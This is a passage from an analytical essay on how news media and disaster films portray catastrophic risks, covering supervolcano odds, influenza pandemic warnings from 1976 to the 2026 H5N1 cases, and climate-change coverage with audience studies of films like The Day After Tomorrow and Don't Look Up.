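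That objection also weakens the USGS's own estimate of the chance of another giant eruption, about 1 in 730,000 per year, because the estimate is little more than the same average turned into a probability. The physical evidence is more reassuring. In 2022 seismologists estimated that 16 to 20% of the rock in Yellowstone's upper magma reservoir was molten. Volcanologists generally think a reservoir needs to be about 35 to 50% molten before it can erupt on a large scale.

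### Which danger is larger

Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, who study volcanic risk, argued in *Nature* in 2022 that governments gave large eruptions too little priority compared with asteroids. They used ice-core records of past eruptions to put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption this century at one in six. They consider large eruptions hundreds of times more likely over that period than asteroid and comet impacts combined, and think they could affect the climate on a similar scale. NASA receives more than $300 million a year for planetary defence, but no comparable programme exists for eruptions.

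The ratio depends on which events one compares. Tambora was a magnitude-7 eruption and is usually estimated to have killed about 100,000 people, mostly near the volcano. The impact that Sagan and Ostro described would kill more than a billion. A magnitude-8 eruption is a closer match for that impact. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated that such eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, with a plausible range of about 5,000 to 48,000 years. Chapman's figure for a civilisation-threatening impact was once in 300,000 years. On these numbers, the eruption is about 18 times more likely than the impact, with a range of about 6 to 60. That is far less than hundreds of times, but it still supports Cassidy and Mani's main point.

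Cassidy and Mani's case about preparation is even stronger. Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the large near-Earth asteroids and tested a way to deflect a small one. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so preparing for one means monitoring volcanoes, storing food and planning for failed harvests. Cassidy and Mani found that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, while Yellowstone has dozens.

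## Pandemic influenza

An influenza pandemic begins when a flu virus that few people are immune to, usually one from birds or pigs, starts to spread easily from person to person. Pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the public learns whether a warning was right much sooner than it does with asteroids. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people and the 2009 pandemic a few hundred thousand, but nobody could have told the two apart from the first few cases. Officials must decide that early how strongly to warn people, and journalists depend heavily on what officials say.

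### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 flu spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Laboratory tests identified a pig virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter.

The warnings grew stronger as the news moved up through the government. Most of the scientists involved thought a pandemic possible but unlikely, but the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office of projections that the virus would "kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate everyone. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study of these decisions written for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials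 for settling on mass vaccination so early, with no plan to reconsider if the virus failed to spread.

The virus had not reappeared by the time vaccination began in October, and it never caused an outbreak outside Fort Dix. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after vaccination at the same clinic. Reporters began counting deaths among vaccinated people, and several states suspended the programme. The deaths were probably coincidental, since a few elderly people in any large group will die of heart disease on a given day. But in December doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and the government stopped the programme. By then more than 40 million Americans had been vaccinated. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

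### Bird flu in 2005

H5N1, a bird flu virus, infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six. It returned in 2003, and by the end of 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 148 cases and 79 deaths. Nearly all the patients had caught it from poultry. H5N1 was new and killed about half the people known to have it, so it ranked high on dread and unfamiliarity.

In September 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations' new coordinator for bird flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. WHO quickly gave a lower range of 2 million to 7.4 million. The BBC's headline, "Bird flu 'could kill 150m people'", was a simple case of disaster framing because it used only the worst figure from Nabarro's very wide range. In November President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. In May 2006 ABC, the network that had shown *The Day After*,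 broadcast a television film called *Fatal Contact: Bird Flu in America*.

The pandemic did not come, but this does not prove Nabarro wrong, because he was estimating how many people would die if one occurred. The 1976 memo, by contrast, had predicted a million deaths that year. H5N1 also remained a threat. By August 2025 WHO had counted 990 human cases since 2003, 475 of them fatal.

Shih, Wijaya and Brossard studied how The New York Times covered bird flu, mad cow disease and West Nile virus. Coverage of all three depended largely on events and rose when officials identified new cases or governments took action. Journalists consistently wrote about what people were doing in response and what the consequences might be, while other themes varied with the disease and the stage of the epidemic. The pattern of attention also differed among the diseases, so Downs's cycle does not describe every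 epidemic equally well. A virus that keeps reaching new countries, as H5N1 did in 2005, gives editors new events to cover.

### Coverage and deaths in 2009

The next pandemic came from pigs instead. In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu. On 29 April WHO raised its alert to phase 5, one step below a pandemic. WNYC Studios' *Stop drop and roll* replayed a clip, already familiar from cable news, in which WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said, "It really is all of humanity that is under threat." The clip left out the end of her sentence, "during a pandemic". On CNN, Rick Sanchez responded, "If you inhabit Earth, you are in danger of being infected."

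In the week of 27 April, media in the 27 countries of the European Union ran 3,463 articles that mentioned the virus, more than the 2,824 they had run on all health subjects combined in a whole month earlier that year. *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years* reports that flu coverage at the end of April was 12 times its normal level.

Reintjes, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Pandemic Public Health Paradox*, compared news coverage in five European countries with the course of the pandemic. They also used a survey from 26 to 30 November (week 48).

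| Country | Peak week of coverage | Peak weeks of deaths | Thought they were unlikely to catch it | Said they were unlikely to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 18 | 49 | 61% | 47% |
| Denmark | 18 | 47 and 50 | 58% | 60% |
| Germany | 18 | 46–50 | 69% | 62% |
| Spain | 18 | 48 | 49% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 44–46 | 50% | 37% |

Coverage peaked in the same week in all five countries, six to seven months before deaths did and before the Czech Republic had confirmed a case. All five had relatively little coverage when most of the deaths occurred. AIDS coverage in the United States also peaked before deaths did, but over eight years.

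Reintjes and colleagues suggest that the early decline in coverage may help explain why so few people got vaccinated (about 8% of the population in Germany, for example). The first death in an epidemic is bigger news than the hundredth, so people may have heard least about the virus when they were most likely to catch it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause. German media were also questioning the vaccine's safety and reporting that soldiers and officials would receive a different one.

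The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. By the end of November the autumn wave had already peaked in Denmark and Spain, so people there who thought they were unlikely to catch the virus may well have been right. Many people had also learned that the illness was usually mild, and they could reasonably skip the vaccine for that reason without having been misled about the chance of infection.

Evidence about public interest in the autumn is mixed. *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years* found online interest 5.7 times lower than in April. Reintjes and colleagues note that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, rose with case numbers in Germany and Spain. But Google built the tool around searches that tracked illness, so many searchers may simply have been sick.

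Thirty-six British telephone surveys measured worry more directly. The share of people worried about catching swine flu ranged from 9.6% to 32.9%. More coverage was associated with more worry during the summer wave, but not before the virus was spreading in Britain or during the autumn and winter.

### Alarming tone and factual error

Many people later accused the media of creating hysteria. *Swine flu and hype* (Klemm, Das and Hartmann, 2016) tested this accusation by reviewing content studies from around the world for three signs of dramatisation: a very large volume of coverage, more emphasis on the threat than on ways for people to protect themselves, and an alarming tone. The review found clear evidence of the first two, but the studies conflicted on tone.

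The best-known study with findings favourable to the press is *UK newspapers' representations of the 2009–10 outbreak of swine flu* (Hilton and Hunt, 2010). Hilton and Hunt expected to find hype because people in their earlier focus groups had complained of it. They analysed 2,374 articles published in eight national newspapers between March 2009 and February 2010. They classed an article as alarmist if it could make a reader anxious and as reassuring if it could calm one.

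| Period | Articles | Alarmist | Reassuring | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2009 | 633 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 88.5% |
| June–August 2009 | 1,082 | 8.1% | 3.2% | 88.6% |
| September–November 2009 | 509 | 9.9% | 4.7% | 86.0% |
| December 2009–February 2010 | 150 | 15.3% | 8.0% | 76.7% |

Hilton and Hunt concluded that the reporting was largely measured. Vasterman and Ruigrok (2013), in *Pandemic alarm in Dutch media*, reached the opposite conclusion about Dutch newspapers and television, where 74% of messages contained alarming frames.

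Dutch journalists may have been more alarmist than British ones, but a gap this large probably also reflects what the researchers counted. A plain report that swine flu had killed another patient would be neutral in tone, yet a researcher looking for alarming frames could reasonably count it as alarming. In Hilton and Hunt's summer sample, 24.5% of articles mentioned that the virus could kill, while 17.3% mentioned that symptoms were usually mild.

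Results from other countries support this reading. *Communicating uncertainty* (Fogarty, Holland and colleagues, 2011) examined 353 items on Sydney television and found 3,086 relevant statements. Of these, 63.4% were about how serious the situation was, 23.6% were assurances from the government and 12.9% were advice for viewers. The researchers still judged the reporting generally non-alarmist. *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* (Husemann and Fischer, 2015) coded 140 newspaper articles in detail. Only 10.7% used fear to persuade readers, while about a third told them they could protect themselves.

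None of these figures measures accuracy. Sanchez's remark on CNN was alarming but roughly true, since later estimates suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of the world's people caught the virus. It misled viewers mainly by leaving out how mild most infections were. A calm article could also be badly wrong. In the summer of 2009, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, presented a worst case of 65,000 British deaths and a best case of 3,100. Fewer than 500 people died, so a newspaper that reported only the best case would still have given a figure more than six times too high.

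### How much of the alarm came from officials

Vasterman and Ruigrok also examined statements by the experts and public health officials quoted in the Dutch news, and found that about the same share were alarming as in the coverage as a whole. They concluded that the media's alarm was based on what their sources said. The British coverage is consistent with this, since the figure of 65,000 deaths came from Donaldson.

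This doesn't entirely clear the journalists, because they choose whom to quote. If reporters mostly call worried experts, their sources will sound as alarming as their articles, whatever other experts think. More reassuring views were available in the week of Chan's warning, when the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Scientists see this flu strain as relatively mild." Journalists also change what officials tell them. *Coverage of Epidemics in American Newspapers* (2018) compared 5,006 articles on H1N1, Ebola and Zika with the CDC's guidelines for communicating in a crisis, and found substantial differences between what the agency wanted to convey and what newspapers printed.

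The evidence suggests that much of the alarm came from officials and that journalists added to it, mainly by publishing so many stories. Kasperson and colleagues had predicted that the volume of coverage could amplify a risk even when the reports were accurate.

### The charge against the World Health Organization

WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Governments bought enormous quantities of vaccine, much of which went unused. In 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, called it a "false pandemic" and accused drug companies of influencing WHO's declaration. A report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO and national governments for wasting public money and frightening people unnecessarily. In the *BMJ*, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that some of the scientists who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work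 for companies that stood to profit from it.

Critics also accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic. Until May 2009, a page on its website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO then removed the phrase. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition, which depended on how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. When declaring the pandemic, Chan had said that most patients recovered fully without treatment. She also denied that commercial interests had entered the decision "for one second".

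In 2011 an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, reported finding no evidence of wrongdoing. It criticised WHO for having no consistent way to describe severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The lack of a consistent way to describe severity probably confused the public more than the secrecy did, because many people took "pandemic" to mean an outbreak as severe as the 1918 one, while WHO used the word for any virus that was spreading widely.

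The charge of hype also depends on how many people died. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most victims were never tested. In 2012 an international team led by the CDC's Fatimah Dawood estimated the true number at about 284,500, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. That is similar to or lower than the toll of an ordinary flu season, but ordinary flu mostly kills the elderly. About 80% of those who died in 2009 were under 65, so the average death took more years of life. It was wrong to call the pandemic "false", although it was far milder than officials had feared.

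### *Outbreak* and *Contagion*

Films had led people to imagine a much more dramatic pandemic than the one they experienced in 2009. In Wolfgang Petersen's *Outbreak* (1995), a monkey carries a fictional African virus to a small town in California. Victims bleed and die within days, and the army plans to bomb the town. At the last moment, scientists catch the monkey and use it to produce a cure. In *Contagious* (2008), the literary scholar Priscilla Wald calls the standard plot of such stories the "outbreak narrative". It begins with the discovery of a new infection, follows the infection through the networks that spread it, and ends when experts contain it.

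News reports can follow the same plot. Two months after the film *Outbreak* opened, Ebola broke out in Kikwit, in what was then Zaire. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar found that before the epidemic, popular coverage of new diseases had focused on mutating viruses and the danger of worldwide contagion. Once the epidemic was under way, journalists began to reassure readers that doctors could contain it and that conditions in Zaire were very different from those at home.

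Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011) was a response to swine flu and earlier diseases. Soderbergh and the writer, Scott Z. Burns, consulted epidemiologists, and the film explains how scientists estimate the number of people each patient infects. It also shows a false cure spreading online and a lottery for scarce vaccine. But its virus kills about a quarter of those who catch it, and a vaccine arrives within months. COVID-19 killed around 1% or fewer of the people it infected, and many had no symptoms. Viewers who expected a pandemic to look like the film might have been slow to recognise COVID-19 as one, although no one seems to have tested this.

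People turned to *Contagion* for guidance. Warner Bros. ranked it 270th among its older films in December 2019 and second in early 2020. Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, later said that he had learned from the film about the struggle over who would get vaccine first, and had insisted on ordering enough for every adult, though he added that the film was not his main source of advice. As with Reagan and *The Day After*, this is a politician's later account of a film's influence.

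There is little research on ordinary viewers, and it does not settle whether these films raise people's estimates of the danger. C. Mo Bahk's 2001 study of *Outbreak* examined viewers' beliefs about who or what controls their health, not how likely they thought an epidemic was. In April 2020 Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people and found that fans of horror films reported less distress during the pandemic. Fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse also said they were better prepared. The researchers suggest that such films may let people rehearse a disaster, but people who cope well with fear may also be more likely to enjoy them.

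### False alarms before COVID-19

Decades of warnings about flu had led officials to prepare for a pandemic. The one that came was COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. WHO estimates that almost 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the pandemic. Many commentators have wondered whether earlier false alarms made people less willing to believe the warnings about COVID-19.

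Warnings can be justified even if they lead to a run of false alarms. Suppose scientists discover four new viruses and correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of causing a severe pandemic. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so four false alarms in a row would be the most likely outcome. Yet if a severe pandemic would kill a million people in a country, the expected toll from each virus would be 100,000 deaths, which is easily enough to justify preparing.

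The public sees only that there were four warnings and no disaster. Some evidence that this matters comes from tornadoes, which are common enough for researchers to compare many warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. The same may not hold for pandemic warnings, because they are much rarer and people have years to forget them.

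Distrust was evident in 2009. Hilton and Hunt cite an early British survey in which people who thought the outbreak had been exaggerated were less likely to adopt the recommended precautions. *What the Public Was Saying about the H1N1 Vaccine* counted 260 comments on Canadian news sites that called the media irresponsible and 45 that praised their reporting. Commenters are not typical of the public, but French surveys suggest that the damage could be widespread. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010.

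It is harder to establish whether this distrust lasted until 2020. In December of that year, only about 40% of French adults told the polling firm Ipsos that they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. Yet roughly four in five people in France eventually did, after the government made it difficult for unvaccinated people to visit restaurants. The French also had other reasons to lose trust in the meantime, including disputes over childhood vaccines.

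The effect on preparedness is clearer for mask stockpiles. The United States handed out about 85 million high-filtration masks from its emergency stockpile in 2009 and never replaced most of them. France let its stock of surgical masks shrink after critics accused the government of overspending on swine flu. But false alarms had helped build these reserves. Much of the money, planning and vaccine research available in 2020 dated from the bird flu alarm of 2005.

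In a Dutch student thesis, Jordaans found that newspapers in the Netherlands at first reassured readers and played down the risk of COVID-19. Their coverage became alarming only when the consequences proved worse than expected. Officials may again have influenced the tone. DutchNews' *RIVM ‘played down risk of coronavirus epidemic’ in February 2020* (2022) reports that the national public health agency knew that month that an outbreak could kill more than 30,000 people, but did not publicise the threat. About 40,000 people in the Netherlands died of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. If Dutch journalists relied on officials as much as they had in 2009, when that reliance made their coverage too alarming, it also explains why their early coverage of COVID-19 was too calm.

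In the United States, politics made more difference. Borah (2024) found that right-leaning outlets played down the virus and emphasised the economic cost of lockdowns. People who used conservative media were slightly less likely to keep their distance from others, even after allowing for their political views. *Media Systems and Attention Cycles* (2022) reports that American coverage peaked later than Chinese coverage and then stayed high. Fatigue from earlier flu warnings may have contributed to the slow start, but the evidence for partisanship is more direct, and fatigue would not easily explain why outlets in the same country responded so differently.

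### H5N1 in American cattle

In March 2024 American officials announced that H5N1 had infected dairy cows, which surprised many scientists because cattle had seldom caught this kind of flu. The virus reached more than 1,000 herds by late 2025, and farm workers began to catch it. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces figures from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Between April 2024 and 27 November 2026, 13 American states reported 76 human cases of H5 bird flu, nearly all of them H5N1. Of these people, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to infected poultry farms and three to other animals. The source was unknown for the remaining three.

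Five of the cases came in October and November 2026, in Washington State and Oregon. One patient, a dairy worker with underlying health conditions, died on 1 November. According to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), this was the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or a contaminated environment. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), issued on 23 November, lists three American deaths since 2024 and says nobody in the country is known to have caught the virus from another person. Both agencies rate the risk to the general public as low.

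Three deaths in 76 cases is a fatality rate of about 4%, whereas almost half of the cases WHO has counted worldwide since 2003 were fatal. Both the strains and the testing differ. American officials test farm workers with symptoms as mild as sore eyes, while doctors in poorer countries may test only patients who are already very ill. Serious cases continue elsewhere. CIDRAP's *WHO reports H5N1 death among variant zoonotic flu cases seen this year* lists four human H5N1 cases reported in early 2026, three in Cambodia and one in Bangladesh, where a child died.

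Some news coverage still concentrates on what the bird flu virus could become. Gray (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, that experts were worried about bird flu and seasonal flu circulating at the same time. If one person caught both, the viruses could exchange genes and produce a new virus that spreads between people. This is a real possibility, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 began with a similar exchange. The current risk can still be low, although a reader who sees only the headline might not realise that.

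American officials are now criticized for saying too little, the opposite of the complaint WHO faced in 2010. Avian Flu Diary, a blog that has followed the virus for years, notes that the CDC's November update was its first major one since June and left out many details of the investigation. The European agency twice noted that American authorities had released no information about how the most recent patient, in Oregon, caught the virus.

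## Climate change and disaster films

Unlike a flu pandemic, climate change has no clear start or end. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air, and the damage builds up over decades. But news coverage has surged and slumped several times since the late 1980s, and it fits Downs's issue-attention cycle worse than coverage of any other major existential threat. Researchers studied audiences in several countries for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film about climate change, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

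### Coverage since 2004

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder has counted newspaper articles around the world since January 2004. It now follows 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to MeCCO's *US Television Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (2026). Coverage peaked in December 2009, when governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty, then fell and stayed low for several years. It rose around the Paris agreement of 2015, grew again during the school strikes of 2019 and reached a record in 2021, the year of the Glasgow climate conference.

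Downs allowed for occasional revivals, but his cycle gives no reason to expect a second or third peak higher than the first. The low points seem to have risen too. Global coverage in 2025 was 14% below 2024 and 38% below the 2021 peak, according to MeCCO figures in *Climate Coverage Falls As Risks Rise* (2026). Yet even after four years of decline, newspapers published more about climate change in 2025 than in 12 of the 21 previous years on record.

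The higher floor may not last. MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) reports that coverage was just under 32% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. On an index where 2021 is 100, coverage was about 72 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, and it would be about 42 in 2026 if it fell by 32% over the whole year. Coverage rose 8% in May and 14% in June, when a heatwave broke temperature records in Britain and France. MeCCO also reports that coverage in June was only 13% lower than in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its regional figures, which show falls of 28% or more everywhere except Oceania.

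In Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever*, the American media watchdog FAIR reports that the share of online news pieces containing the phrase "climate change" fell from 2.4% in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025, and to about 1.1% in the first three months of 2026. Because FAIR measured a share of articles rather than a count, the fall shows that American editors have turned away from the subject, and not just that shrinking newspapers are publishing less of everything.

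Public worry has followed a different path from media coverage. Brulle and Jenkins's *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes how American worry grew in 2006 and early 2007, then fell sharply in 2008, a year before coverage peaked around the Copenhagen summit. In 2026, coverage was falling, but about two-thirds of Americans told Yale's pollsters that they were worried, roughly the same share as before.

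### What *The Day After Tomorrow* showed

In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow*, a climate scientist warns the vice president, who dismisses the warning because of the cost of acting on it. Meltwater from the polar ice pours into the North Atlantic and stops a current that carries heat northwards. Grapefruit-sized hail falls on Tokyo, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles and a huge wave floods Manhattan. Giant storms then draw down air so cold that it freezes people almost instantly. A new ice age covers the Northern Hemisphere, and Americans flee to Mexico.

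The current is real and is part of a system that oceanographers call the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, cools, becomes denser and sinks, then returns south at depth. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so enough meltwater and rain could weaken or stop the sinking.

In 2004 scientists disagreed about how likely a shutdown was. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports that some experts surveyed that year refused to give odds because they thought the science too uncertain. In a 2012 critique of the film, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, the climate blog ClimateSight called a complete shutdown this century "extremely unlikely".

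The film's ice age and the speed at which it arrives were much easier to rule out. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *What's After the Day After Tomorrow* explains that the ocean holds too much heat to change within weeks. To a geologist, a change that takes a decade is abrupt. Scientists were investigating a scenario in which the region around the North Atlantic cooled while the rest of the world stayed warm.

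Scientists now take a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation more seriously, though they still disagree about the odds. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse before 2100. Two years later Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperatures that it could collapse around the middle of the century (range 2025 to 2095). Many oceanographers doubted that such records could support such a precise date. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all of them.

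A collapse would be a disaster even without an ice age. In a simulation that René van Westen and colleagues published in 2024, some European cities cooled by 5 to 15°C over about a century. The film greatly exaggerated the speed, but its basic premise looks less far-fetched now than it did when it was released.

### Three studies of the audience

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) estimates that between 70 and 100 million people had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* by mid-September 2004. Reusswig and colleagues studied filmgoers in Germany, and Lowe and colleagues questioned filmgoers in Norwich, England. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz ran national surveys a week before the film's release and four weeks after it. He included extra viewers in the second survey so that he could compare them with people who had not seen the film (*Before and After The Day After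 Tomorrow*, 2004).

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | National samples, plus extra viewers | 301 filmgoers in Norwich | 1,118 filmgoers in six cities |
| Comparison | Viewers and non-viewers | Same people just before and just after | Same people just before and just after |
| Concern or fear | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Fear unchanged |
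| Judged likelihood | Viewers more likely to think warming could stop the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age | Experiencing climate change in one's lifetime: fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale of 1 to 8 | Climate change "very probable": fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

The American figures come from Leiserowitz's own later account, *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which he argues that the film changed opinion "at scale". Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more willing to say they would change their behaviour.

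But people choose which films to see. If those already concerned about the climate were more likely to buy a ticket, viewers would be more concerned than non-viewers even if the film had no effect. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, which removes part of the problem, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. In Germany, 36% of filmgoers gave an interest in climate as one of their reasons for coming. In Norwich only 5% did, and most came because they had liked the trailer.

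Even if the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, it would have shifted national opinion by only about one point, because about 10% of Americans saw it in cinemas. Leiserowitz told Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* that the film still affected American opinion more than Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* because so many more people saw it.

The European researchers questioned the same people in the cinema before and after the film, which avoided a comparison with non-viewers. The gap was only a few hours, so outside events could hardly have affected the answers, as they may have done with *The Day After*. But neither team had a control group that saw a different film. Some people may have changed their answers because they were asked the same questions twice or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The results also apply only to people who chose to see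 this film.

Concern in Norwich rose slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. About 61% of people gave the same answer before and after, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, which suggests that the film created a general unease about the environment.

### Why concern rose and belief fell

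Lowe and colleagues conclude that the film reduced belief in the likelihood of extreme events, but their figures show a small fall on a different question, how likely people thought they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes. Viewers called the plot far-fetched but did not, on average, rule out sudden climate change as the film portrayed it. Their average answer when asked about it was 4.34 out of 8, about the middle of the scale.

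Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, but it seemed less probable to viewers afterwards. They suggest that most Germans had pictured climate change as slow warming, with the worst damage far away and in the future. The film presented it as a sudden freeze in rich countries, which viewers might reasonably have thought less likely. Most of those who changed their minds moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%.

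This may also explain how viewers could become more concerned at the same time. Concern depends partly on how bad an outcome would be, and the film made climate change look much worse. Someone who had been nearly certain of a moderate problem might come to fear a terrible one that they considered less certain.

The viewers in Norwich also had trouble telling which parts to believe. One said nobody could see "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Another thought the story would have seemed more serious if it had come from the BBC. In Germany, only about 10% of viewers dismissed the film as pure fiction, and about 80% thought it exaggerated something scientifically sound.

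The American results look different partly because Leiserowitz asked about different things. A viewer could believe that warming could stop the Gulf Stream and still be less sure that the climate will change. But Leiserowitz also reports that American viewers were more convinced that climate change was real, which conflicts with the German result. The Potsdam Institute's *Climate change à la Hollywood* (2004) attributes the contrast to culture and politics, since climate was a much smaller public issue in the United States than in Europe.

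This is plausible, because more than 90% of the German filmgoers already thought climate change probable before the film started. But the methods also differed. If the American viewers had been more convinced than other people to begin with, Leiserowitz would have found them more convinced afterwards even if the film had made them slightly less so.

Another British study, by Andrew Balmford and colleagues, had similarly mixed results. The researchers surveyed some people before the film and others after it, asking how they would spend an imaginary $1,000. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen the film would give more of the money to limiting climate change but were less likely to understand the science.

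### How long the effects lasted

Interest in global warming rose for about a month around the film's release. Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites about the subject was higher from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites on the day of the release and missed the first part of the increase.

Immediately after the film, 44% of the viewers surveyed in Norwich said they already did things to reduce climate change and would try to do more. A month later, Lowe and colleagues invited participants back for discussion groups, and 11 came. One was recycling more, but the sense of urgency had mostly faded. Several said the film had not told them what they could do.

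In Germany the loss of certainty lasted longer. Reusswig and colleagues reached 101 of their filmgoers by telephone about four weeks later. The number who gave the highest answer for the probability of climate change had fallen from 48 before the film to 30 just after it, and was 33 in the phone survey. The sample is small and limited to people willing to be called, but the film seems to have left a doubt that remained after the excitement had faded.

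### *Don't Look Up*

In Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up*, released on Netflix in December 2021, two astronomers discover a comet heading for the Earth, and politicians, television presenters and a technology billionaire ignore, mock or try to profit from the news. The film never mentions climate change directly, as Doyle notes in *Communicating climate change in Don't Look Up*, but McKay and its stars promoted it as a story about climate inaction. Commentators in The Conversation argued that the film's popularity would make the public treat climate change as more important. Whether or not it did, global media coverage of climate change never returned to its 2021 level.

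Two American surveys appear to disagree about how Republicans responded to the film *Don't Look Up*. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, drew on more than 2,700 responses for Potential Energy, a climate campaign group. They report that support for immediate government action was 1% higher among Democrats who watched the film and 9% higher among independents, but 15% lower among Republicans. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed 2,045 people in April and May 2022. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had become deeply absorbed in the story held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

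Both findings could be correct, because a Republican who watched with irritation counts as a viewer in the first survey but not as an absorbed viewer in the second. Neither finding is good evidence that the film changed minds, though Marshall and Lu describe their result as an effect of watching. People who already care about the climate are more likely to become absorbed in a film that takes their side, and people who enjoy disagreeing with Hollywood films may watch it for that reason.

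An experiment can solve this problem because the researchers decide who watches what. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an experiment of this kind in Britain, using short climate fiction videos. The title suggests that fiction can affect what people give as well as what they say, though a short video is very different from a two-hour film that people choose to watch.

### The dispute over doom

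Climate journalists and scientists have argued for years about "doom" reporting, which presents catastrophe as near or unavoidable. The best-known clash followed David Wallace-Wells's article "The Uninhabitable Earth", which *New York* magazine published in July 2017. He deliberately described the worst outcomes that scientists thought possible, including lethal heat, famine and economic collapse. Researchers later adapted the article's opening as the "doom and gloom" message in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a test of climate messages in 63 countries.

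Wallace-Wells argued that far more people were complacent about the climate than paralysed by fear, so journalists should worry more about saying too little. Other writers have defended alarm on similar grounds. When critics complained that the film *Don't Look Up* was too despairing, an opinion article in Common Dreams (2022) replied that fossil-fuel companies had misled the public for decades and that the danger to humanity was now acute. Gale Sinatra and Barbara Hofer, in DeSmog's *Don't Look Up*, call it a myth that the public can't accept disturbing facts. They say people can cope with climate anxiety by learning more and talking about it, and cite an international survey in which 80% of respondents were willing to change how they lived.

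There is also a scientific case for paying attention to the worst outcomes. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the possibility of warming above 3°C, although such warming could do so much damage that even a small chance of it mattered. On this view, a newspaper that reports only the most likely outcome leaves out much of the risk.

The climate scientist Michael Mann was among the first to object to Wallace-Wells's article. He thought it exaggerated some dangers, such as the release of methane from thawing Arctic ground, and warned that people who believe catastrophe is inevitable have no reason to prevent it. Other scientists have criticised journalists for describing a scenario of very high emissions as "business as usual" when it had become unlikely. In 2022 Wallace-Wells wrote that cheaper renewable energy and new policies had, in five years, almost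 halved the warming scientists expected. His 2017 article described a possible future, but many readers probably took it as a forecast.

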